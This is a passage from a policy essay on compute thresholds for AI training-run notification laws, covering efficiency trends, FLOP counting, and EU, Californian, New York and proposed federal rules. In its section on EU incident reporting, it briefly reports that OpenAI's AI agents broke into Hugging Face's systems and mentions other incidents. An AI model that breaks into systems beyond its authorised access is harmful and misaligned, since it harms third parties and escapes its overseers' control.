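The disclosure matters for a current debate in Washington. Anthropic has drafted a federal safety bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote in October that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

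Sacks may be right about the very largest runs. But if several of the year's best models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a threshold close to 10^27 would miss them, and 10^25 is within a factor of ten of the frontier that matters for safety.

His "eventually" is easier to defend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, the 10^25 run that Heim and Koessler priced at $7 million in 2024 would cost about $2 million in 2027, which many start-ups could afford.

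One answer is to raise the threshold, and another is to exempt small companies by revenue, as California does. If companies only have to notify the government, keeping the form short and accepting more notices seems better than either. Three hundred notices over several years is not many for a government office to read, though three hundred safety cases would be a lot.

### How quickly a threshold goes stale

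Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. They improve the design of the network, the choice of data and the training procedure. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, a result that takes *C* FLOP today will take

C / r^t

after *t* years. With a threefold improvement each year, what took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would then miss a model as capable as the ones it was written for, and so would one with a threshold of 10^25.

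A common assumption, based largely on older models, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that this compute halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly factor between 1.8 and 6.3.

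Estimates for recent models tend to be higher. *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate of about six times a year but uses three in its own cautious calculation. In their later work with 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues also compared individual models that had matched an older one with less compute. They found yearly reductions in compute of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but they call the method quite unreliable because so few models qualified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

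About six seems the best single figure for setting a threshold in 2026, with a plausible range from two to ten. The 2024 study is the more careful one, but its data stop before reasoning models existed.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 2.7 times | 5.1 × 10^24 | 2.3 years |
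| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

The right-hand column also shows how long a tenfold margin lasts. If a regulator had based a threshold of 10^25 on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a sixfold annual change would have used up the whole margin by the autumn of 2026.

#### Why the rate may not carry over to small runs

These figures should not be applied to much smaller runs, because some improvements only work well in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might save 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient.

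*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in real training experiments. The usual estimate implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold over ten years, but for runs of around 10^16 FLOP, the improvement could be as little as 20-fold. So the last two rows of the table probably overstate what a developer could do with 10^23 FLOP in 2029, and MIRI's threshold of 10^22 FLOP may stay safe for longer than a simple extrapolation suggests. How much longer is hard to say, because the 20-fold figure is for runs a million times smaller than that threshold.

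The same paper found that progress is very uneven. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that language models now use alone accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. A smooth yearly rate is an average over a few large jumps, and a regulator can't know when the next one will come.

#### The complaint that 10^26 catches too few

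McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the American state laws already have this problem. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, they do not meet the compute test for a frontier model in California and New York. (How to count the compute of a model built from an earlier one is a separate problem.) backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, noted that McCandlish's figure includes post-training and thought it very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute.

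Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Claude Fable, may have used more. He also argued that what matters is the compute at which the more dangerous abilities appear. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. His numbers are guesses from outside the company, but the reasoning is sound, and it means a threshold too high to catch ordinary frontier models can still catch the most worrying ones.

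Combining the threshold with a company-wide duty would cover Anthropic's smaller runs, as long as one of its models had crossed the threshold. Covering a newcomer that never crosses it would require a lower threshold.

### Ways to revise it

A legislature can write the threshold into the statute and change it by passing another law. Developers then know which training runs the law covers, and no official can quietly exempt a favoured company. But few legislatures amend a technical law every year, and if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it falls 36-fold during a two-year delay. California's SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute, but eases this problem a little by requiring the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, beginning by January 2027, on whether legislators should update the definition of a frontier model.

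The quicker way to revise the threshold is to let an agency amend it. Scholefield and colleagues found this power in the EU's AI Act, the US executive order and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In the EU, the Commission amends the threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

Companies that want a higher threshold will lobby any agency with the power to change it. A legislature could guard against this by letting the agency lower the threshold on its own but requiring it to publish evidence before raising it. To protect developers, whose training runs can last for months, a new threshold should apply only to runs that begin after a notice period, with a short form for runs already under way.

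#### Reviews on a timetable

Under Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler think it may need revision as often as every couple of months. The interval matters because, at a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a quarter in two months and by five-sixths in a year.

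A treaty's members may review the threshold but fail to agree on a new one. If the old number then stays in force, deadlock favours those who want weaker rules. The drafters could instead have the threshold fall on a fixed schedule, say by half every six months, unless the members vote to stop it. It would then fall fourfold each year, somewhat slower than the best estimate of efficiency gains. The drafters would also want a way to call an emergency meeting, because much of past progress came in jumps.

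#### A threshold that follows the largest model

All of these methods revise an absolute number. A law could instead cover any run that uses more than a set share of the compute of the largest run so far, such as 10%. This would address the complaint that absolute thresholds catch too many models. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 notable models in 2030 come within a factor of ten of that year's largest run, compared with a cumulative total of 235 above 10^26 FLOP by then.

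Setting the threshold at 10% of the largest training run would also make every company's duties depend on one company's plans. Before February 2025, the largest model for which Epoch AI has an estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3 that month, the threshold would have jumped to 4.6 × 10^25. New models on the scale of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, both at about 3.8 × 10^25, would then have fallen below the threshold without being any less capable. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

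The gap between a relative threshold and the compute needed for a given ability widens each year. The International AI Safety Report puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, so after two years the threshold would be about 25 times as high. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 36-fold over the same period. A model that was exactly at the original threshold could then be reproduced with about 1/900 of the compute that would trigger a notice.

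#### Measuring loss instead

Some developers are considering a measure that would not become outdated in this way. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on a model's loss, or average error, after pre-training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better methods lower the loss directly, so nobody would have to estimate the rate of progress and adjust for it.

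Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and it would make a poor trigger for advance notice because developers can only forecast it before a run. It might serve better as evidence in a review. If companies reported both loss and compute for each model, an agency could compare the compute needed to reach a given loss last year and this year, instead of relying on estimates as far apart as two and ten.

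#### Up or down?

A government that mainly wants early warning of new abilities can let its threshold rise with the frontier, but one that wants to find everyone close to an ability already known to be dangerous needs a threshold that falls over time. Much of the disagreement between people who find 10^25 too low and people who find 10^26 too high is about which purpose the threshold should serve.

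A notification law could do both with two thresholds, but for now one is enough. At 10^25 FLOP, the burden is still light and the law would cover many of the efficient models that a 10^26 threshold misses. But 10^25 leaves no margin. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Claude Opus 4, would take almost exactly 10^25 after eighteen months. An agency that adopted this threshold today should expect to lower it within a year and to keep lowering it. That cannot continue indefinitely, because these training runs would eventually fit in small, ordinary-looking buildings, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be very hard to find.

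## Counting the computation in a training run

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only useful if a developer and an official who count the same run get roughly the same answer. One standard method uses the size of the model and its training data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes both and lets developers use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

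### Counting from the model and its data

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training compute is approximately

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards to find out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the error depends on each parameter and how it depends on the signals passing between the layers of the network. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction, which adds four more.

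Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just under the 10^26 at which the California and New York laws begin to apply.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters but used only 400 billion for each token, the answer would still be 9.6 × 10^25. Using the total would give 4.8 × 10^26, which is five times too high. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but it is meant for "dense" models, which use all of them for every token.

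Repeated data counts every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

### Counting from the chips

The other formula needs no information about the model:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Chips fall well short of their peak speed in practice, mostly because they have to wait for data from memory or from each other. Suppose the developer trains the same model on 50,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and all of them together deliver 2 × 10^19. The run takes 4.8 million seconds, or about 56 days:

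50,000 × 4,800,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

It passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on day six.

The developer then spends another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on post-training, which brings the total to 1.16 × 10^26. At the same speed, this takes between eleven and twelve days, and the total passes 10^26 on the third day. A law that counted only the first stage would not cover the model.

### When the two answers differ

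The number of chips, the time and the peak speed are easy to establish, so an error in the chip formula usually comes from the share of peak speed the chips actually reach. The Commission assumed 50% in its examples. If an official did the same here, the first stage would come to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and would seem to cross the American threshold before post-training had begun. Software that reports how much of the time a chip is busy doesn't measure this share, because a chip can be busy almost constantly and still do only 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of.

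Engineers often calculate the share by dividing the token formula's answer by the computation the chips could have done at full speed. The two methods then agree automatically, so neither is a check on the other.

Counts can differ significantly when the chips do work that the token formula ignores. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, the formula's multiplier rises from six to eight, and the total in the example rises from 9.6 × 10^25 operations to 1.28 × 10^26. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work. The American definitions don't mention it, although counting it in this example moves the first stage from below 10^26 to above it.

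The formula also underestimates the compute used on long texts. A transformer compares each token with those before it, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. For a network that represents each token with 16,384 numbers, these comparisons add about 4% to the compute on texts of 8,000 tokens, but around two-thirds on texts of 131,000. The Commission tries to exclude such cases by limiting the formula to "large" models, but its test compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the text length, which any modern language model would pass. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 scaling laws paper that the Commission cites uses the width of the network (16,384 in this example) instead of its parameter count.

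The token formula works worst for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from some of them. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token, and learning takes six. If the model writes ten answers of equal length and learns from one, the total is 26 operations per parameter for each token it learns from, but the formula counts only six. The chip formula is therefore better for most post-training. For the first stage of training, a regulator could reasonably ask for both figures and an explanation of any large gap between them.

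### What the total includes

Even a developer that can measure computation perfectly must decide which computation to count toward a model. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For its much lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is "general-purpose", developers count only the computation that directly changes the model's parameters.

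Under California's law, the total covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York copied this definition almost word for word.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York definitions |
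|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training models whose parameters go into the new one | Counted | Not clear |
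| Training a teacher model for distillation, or a reward model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counted in full | Counted in full |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model has produced for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission wants all 100 counted, because the developer needed them to find those ten. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and its developer trains it on the best 1 trillion. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 2.4 × 10^24, for a total of 1.04 × 10^25. If the discarded tokens weren't counted, the total would be 3.2 × 10^24.

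Compute from a failed run counts only if some of the work survives in the model. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". If a run fails halfway, the compute used in the first half is presumably excluded when the developer starts again from scratch, but if the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy counts because the new model inherits its parameters.

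The same reasoning applies to merged models. A developer can average the parameters of two related models to make one that is better than either. If each took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission would count 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the merged model. The American definitions refer to "the original training run", in the singular, so it is unclear whether they would count both runs.

Low-precision arithmetic stores numbers in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16, and the same chip can typically do about twice as many of these operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This keeps the rule simple, and the token formula gives the same total for a model at any precision. A developer using the chip formula has to use the chip's peak speed for the precision it trained in, or the total could be half what it should be. California and New York count "integer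 or floating-point operations", so chips that train with whole numbers are covered too.

Developers have a reason to move work into any category that a rule excludes. The Commission has said that its list of exclusions may change as the technology changes.

### Models built from other models

When a developer improves its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds up all the compute from the start of the first large run. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 6 × 10^25 to turn it into a successor, the successor counts as 1.2 × 10^26. The American definitions, which add later modifications to the original run, should give the same result. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models each took less than 10^26 FLOP, but a figure like this is enough to determine a company's legal position only if it includes the compute for any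 earlier model the new one was built from.

Thousands of firms adapt models they didn't train, so modification by a different firm needs a separate rule. The Commission regards such a firm as the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk. As a guide, it considers a change significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

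In the example, a third of the original model's 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP is about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm that used more than this to modify the model would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for the most capable models, though its documentation would only have to cover its changes. If the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. For a model in the EU's strictest class, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit in the example.

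The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed number because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. In effect, a modification meets the test if the second firm used about a third as much data as the first. That is fair to people who adapt small models, but it sets a very high threshold for large ones. In the example, another firm could use 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, nearly four times the amount that triggers notification for a new model, and stay below the limit. Repeating all of the original post-training would also fall below it, since that made up only 17% of the total compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A third seems too high for a notification duty, though officials could still treat a smaller modification as significant because the criterion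 is only indicative.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That is 30% of the computation used to train a 10^26 FLOP model, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a 10^27 FLOP model.

The laws that passed have no separate test for a firm that adapts another firm's model. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places its duties on a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the 10^26 test. The most natural reading is that the law applies to such a firm only once it uses 10^26 FLOP of its own. But the Act's definition of the model includes the original run, which makes this reading less certain, and a court may eventually have to decide.

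The EU's counting rules appear unchanged since they came out. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mainly concern high-risk systems and AI-generated content, and none affects how compute is counted. The law firm dates the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to 2026, probably by mistake, since it gives the same 10^23 criterion and the Commission's publication page is dated 18 July 2025. Experts and EU governments have pressed for a change to the 10^25 threshold itself, but the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

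### Estimating the total before the run

A developer can estimate the total in advance by putting its planned numbers of parameters and tokens into the token formula and adding an allowance for synthetic data and post-training. It can then compare the result with the amount of computation its reserved chips could perform. Post-training is the hardest part to predict, because a developer may continue it for as long as the model keeps improving.

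The European Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits (1.2 × 10^26 in the example) and explaining how they reached it. If it is below, they must track their compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, in case later work pushes the total above the threshold.

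The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30% of the reported figure, provided it is the developer's honest judgement and the developer has documented its assumptions. In the example, the true total could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26. The error would make no difference in the EU, because the whole range is far above the threshold there. It would matter in New York, where the threshold of 10^26 falls within the range and the definition of a frontier model specifies neither a counting method nor a margin of error.

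In the EU, the margin matters most for developers who expect to finish just below 10^25. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 could end up at 1.04 × 10^25 even if its forecast was reasonable, and the Commission might then learn of the run only when it was nearly over. A notification law could avoid this by requiring notice whenever the estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24, because a 30% overrun would then cross the threshold. Developers would also have to report some runs that never reach 10^25.

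## Who files the notice, when, and what the government does with it

A developer that has estimated its training run at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP has already done most of the work needed to file a notice, but in most places it does not have to send the estimate to anyone. Only two of the main instruments written so far have required developers to tell a government about a training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied above 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act applies above 10^25 FLOP, although it formally requires developers to report a model rather than a run.

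| Instrument | Must a developer report a training run? | What it files | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's draft rule | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions | Revoked January 2025; rule never final |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Yes in effect, above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks | In force |
| California, SB 53 | No | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | In force |
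| New York, RAISE Act | No | Similar, plus a statement about the company | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Similar, plus audits from 2028 | Signed July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nothing compulsory | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | No | Yearly company registration, plus reports like California's | Bill in committee |
| China's generative AI rules | No | Filing and security assessment for public services | In force |

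The American state laws use 10^26 FLOP only to decide which developers they cover. According to John Bailey's October 2026 comparison for AEI, the laws' duties concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and a covered developer can start a run without telling anyone. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests why the laws don't require notice. The state bills that passed were modest and followed existing industry practice, while the more demanding bills failed. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but they did not routinely announce their training runs to a government.

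### Developer or cloud provider

The developer is the obvious party to file the notice because it knows what it is about to train. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but it may not know whether the customer is training a model or running one for its users.

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their training, and anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second to report its location and computing power. It also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule for this in January 2024 but never finished it.

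The cluster threshold was too high to be much of a check on developers. The developer with 400 billion active parameters has 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, so its cluster peaks at 5 × 10^19, half the reporting threshold. Nobody would have had to report that cluster, even though the developer would have had to report the training run. At 40% of peak, a cluster needs a peak of about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, so a threshold near that level would have made more sense.

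A law must also specify which developers have to file. The most developed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its registration duty applies only to a developer that has trained or started training a model above 10^26 FLOP and that, over three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill combines the figures for affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid the test by splitting a firm. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion of its investors' money but had no revenue would not need to register, though it would still have to report incidents.

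### Before training, during it or before release

The case for notice before training rather than at release is that some dangers arise before release. Thieves could steal a model while it is still training, and the developer's own staff might use it for months before any customer does.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out Executive Order 14110. The rule would have required a company to notify the department each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned to start one within six months. The department would usually have learned of a run before it began, though a company that made its plans early in a quarter could have started training before the notice was due.

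Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission from the day its model meets the threshold or the day it learns that the model will. The deadline can therefore depend on when the developer knew, which officials can't easily establish. In its guidelines, the Commission partly addresses this by expecting developers to estimate training compute before the large run begins.

Most of the other rules don't apply until release. California requires a report on a new frontier model before or at the time of deployment, and the FRONTIER Act copies this requirement. China's rules apply when a company offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. They have no compute threshold, and they exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The rules require the company to file details of its algorithm within ten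 working days of starting the service, but in practice the authorities expect it to pass a security assessment before launch.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers the period just before release but does not require developers to file a notice. Under its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The access period ends when those partners get the model, which may be before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered access for two days would still be within the order's terms.

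The drawback of requiring notice before training is that plans change. A developer may cancel a run, double it or extend post-training by a month. The simplest answer is to accept an honest estimate at the start and require a correction if it turns out to be badly wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger needs a way to detect material changes made in post-training, and a duty to correct the notice would provide one.

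### What the notice contains

A useful notice could fit on two pages. It would give the developer's name, a contact person, the location of the data centre, the planned dates, the number and type of chips, and the estimated FLOP and how it was estimated. It would also name any earlier model the new one builds on and describe how the company will protect the parameters from theft. Officials do not need the model's design or training data to know that a run is coming.

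The EU's notice is narrower and in practice contains little more than the compute estimate and its basis. Under the Commerce draft, a company would first have told the department little more than that it had a reportable run or cluster. The department would then have asked about the training, the security around it, who owned and held the model's parameters, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

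The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register themselves but not their individual training runs. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty is $10,000 a day. The statement covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contact people, so a company could file in January and start five runs by June without filing anything new with the registry. This is registration rather than licensing, because nothing in the bill lets officials refuse a properly completed statement. New York's amended law requires a similar statement from large developers.

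### Which agency receives it, and what the agency may do

The agencies that receive these filings have little in common. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly runs export controls, would have handled the 2024 notices. The EU's notices go to the Commission's AI Office. New York's filings go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. California's confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models count as covered.

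An agency that receives a notice can record it, ask questions, test the model or stop the work. The Commerce draft provided for only the first two. A company would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, and the department could not have delayed the run in the meantime.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act does not expressly let the Office halt a training run, so an early notice mainly gives the Office time to prepare questions and tests.

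California has no comparable power to intervene. Under SB 53, its attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a test or stop a release. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without setting a particular standard.

China's filing system works much more like a licence, because a public generative AI service cannot lawfully operate until it has completed registration. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 services that had done so by the end of 2024. The assessment mostly covers the content a service produces, including politically forbidden content, so it gives officials a lot of control over chatbots but little information about dangerous capabilities or large training runs.

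The FRONTIER Act goes further than any other American text in letting the government stop a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Violations cost up to $10 million a day.

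The Secretary could suspend a training run, but the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the Secretary that a run exists. Officials would have to learn of the danger from an incident report, an outside auditor or the company's quarterly summary of risks from internal use. All of these are likely to come after the model's capabilities have started to emerge. Adding planned runs to the disclosure statement would fix most of this problem with very little added burden.

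The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. This is another weakness if developers keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with less compute, because the threshold would then need to fall. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, so states probably could not fill the gap. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, with no later action by September.

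The government needs qualified staff to use any of these powers. According to LawAI, an earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre. The version introduced in July lets the Under Secretary charge fees to cover the cost of registration, and the sponsors mention no other budget in their summary. Testing frontier models costs much more than reading registration forms.

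### How the EU's duty has worked so far

The Commission could not fine developers for ignoring the notification duty until August 2026. The notices are confidential, but the Commission must publish a list of the models in the Act's strictest class. Outsiders can see somewhat more of how developers handle a related duty to report serious incidents.

OpenAI notified the EU after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this uneven reporting at least partly to uncertainty about what the reporting duty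 covers.

Article 52 should suffer less from this problem because it relies on a numerical threshold, whereas deciding whether an event counts as a "serious incident" takes judgement. Developers close to the threshold of 10^25 have room to argue about the count, but one far above it, at 1.2 × 10^26 for example, has very little.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model settles its plans on 1 December 2026. The first stage of training runs from 1 March to 25 April 2027 and uses 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training runs from 26 April to 7 May and brings the total to 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP. Staff then use the model internally until its release on 15 July. The company sells in Europe, has revenue above $500 million and sends its summaries to California at the end of each quarter.

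| Rules | Date of filing | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | By 15 December 2026 | The model will take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and how the developer reached that figure |
| Commerce Department's 2024 draft, had it become law | By 15 January 2027, with answers about a month after the department asks | The company plans a run above 10^26 FLOP; then details of security, ownership and test results |
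| California, SB 53 | About 30 June 2027 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| California, SB 53 | By 15 July 2027 | Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, with summaries of the risk assessments |

The European notice arrives eleven weeks before training starts, and the American one would have arrived more than six weeks before. California receives nothing specific about a model until it has existed for nearly two months, and neither California document has to include the run's compute figure or dates.

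The early dates depend on when the developer makes its plans. If it did not make its estimate until 28 February, its European notice would be due on 14 March, two weeks into the run and eight days after the run passed 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commerce draft, a company that settled its plans on 4 January instead of 1 December would have had until 15 April to file, when the first stage was more than three-quarters finished. A law meant to secure advance notice should therefore tie the deadline to the start of the run, for example 30 days before it.

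In this case, neither stage exceeds 10^26 FLOP alone, so the Commerce draft would have required the company to report only if the two stages counted as one run. The draft defined training to include both pre-training and fine-tuning, which suggests they would have.

### The cost of filing

Commerce estimated in 2024 that its rule would affect at most about 15 companies and take them roughly 5,000 hours a year in total. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million, or about $67,000 per company. Agencies often underestimate paperwork, but even ten times that cost per company would be about 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for renting the chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

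Startups worry more about indirect costs. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, a group that represents startups, argues that rules for the most resource-heavy models also affect the small companies that build on them. That is plausible for audits and safety frameworks, which can delay a model's release or raise its price, but a two-page notice seems unlikely to do either.

A better complaint is that the state requirements duplicate one another. A developer already has to comply with California's law, will soon have to comply with New York's and Illinois's, and may have to send each state slightly different documents. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI wants Congress to write the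 state requirements into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). For notification, a single federal form that states could consult would address this complaint without removing any duty.

### Trade secrets and leaks

A notice of a planned run is commercially sensitive even if it contains nothing about the model's design. A rival or investor who learned the date and size of a run could work out roughly when the company's next model was coming and how much the company was spending on it.

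Existing laws deal with this partly by letting companies redact what they publish. In California, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redaction and keeps the full version for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to send the full version to the Under Secretary. Notices of training runs need not be public. An agency could publish only the number it received each year.

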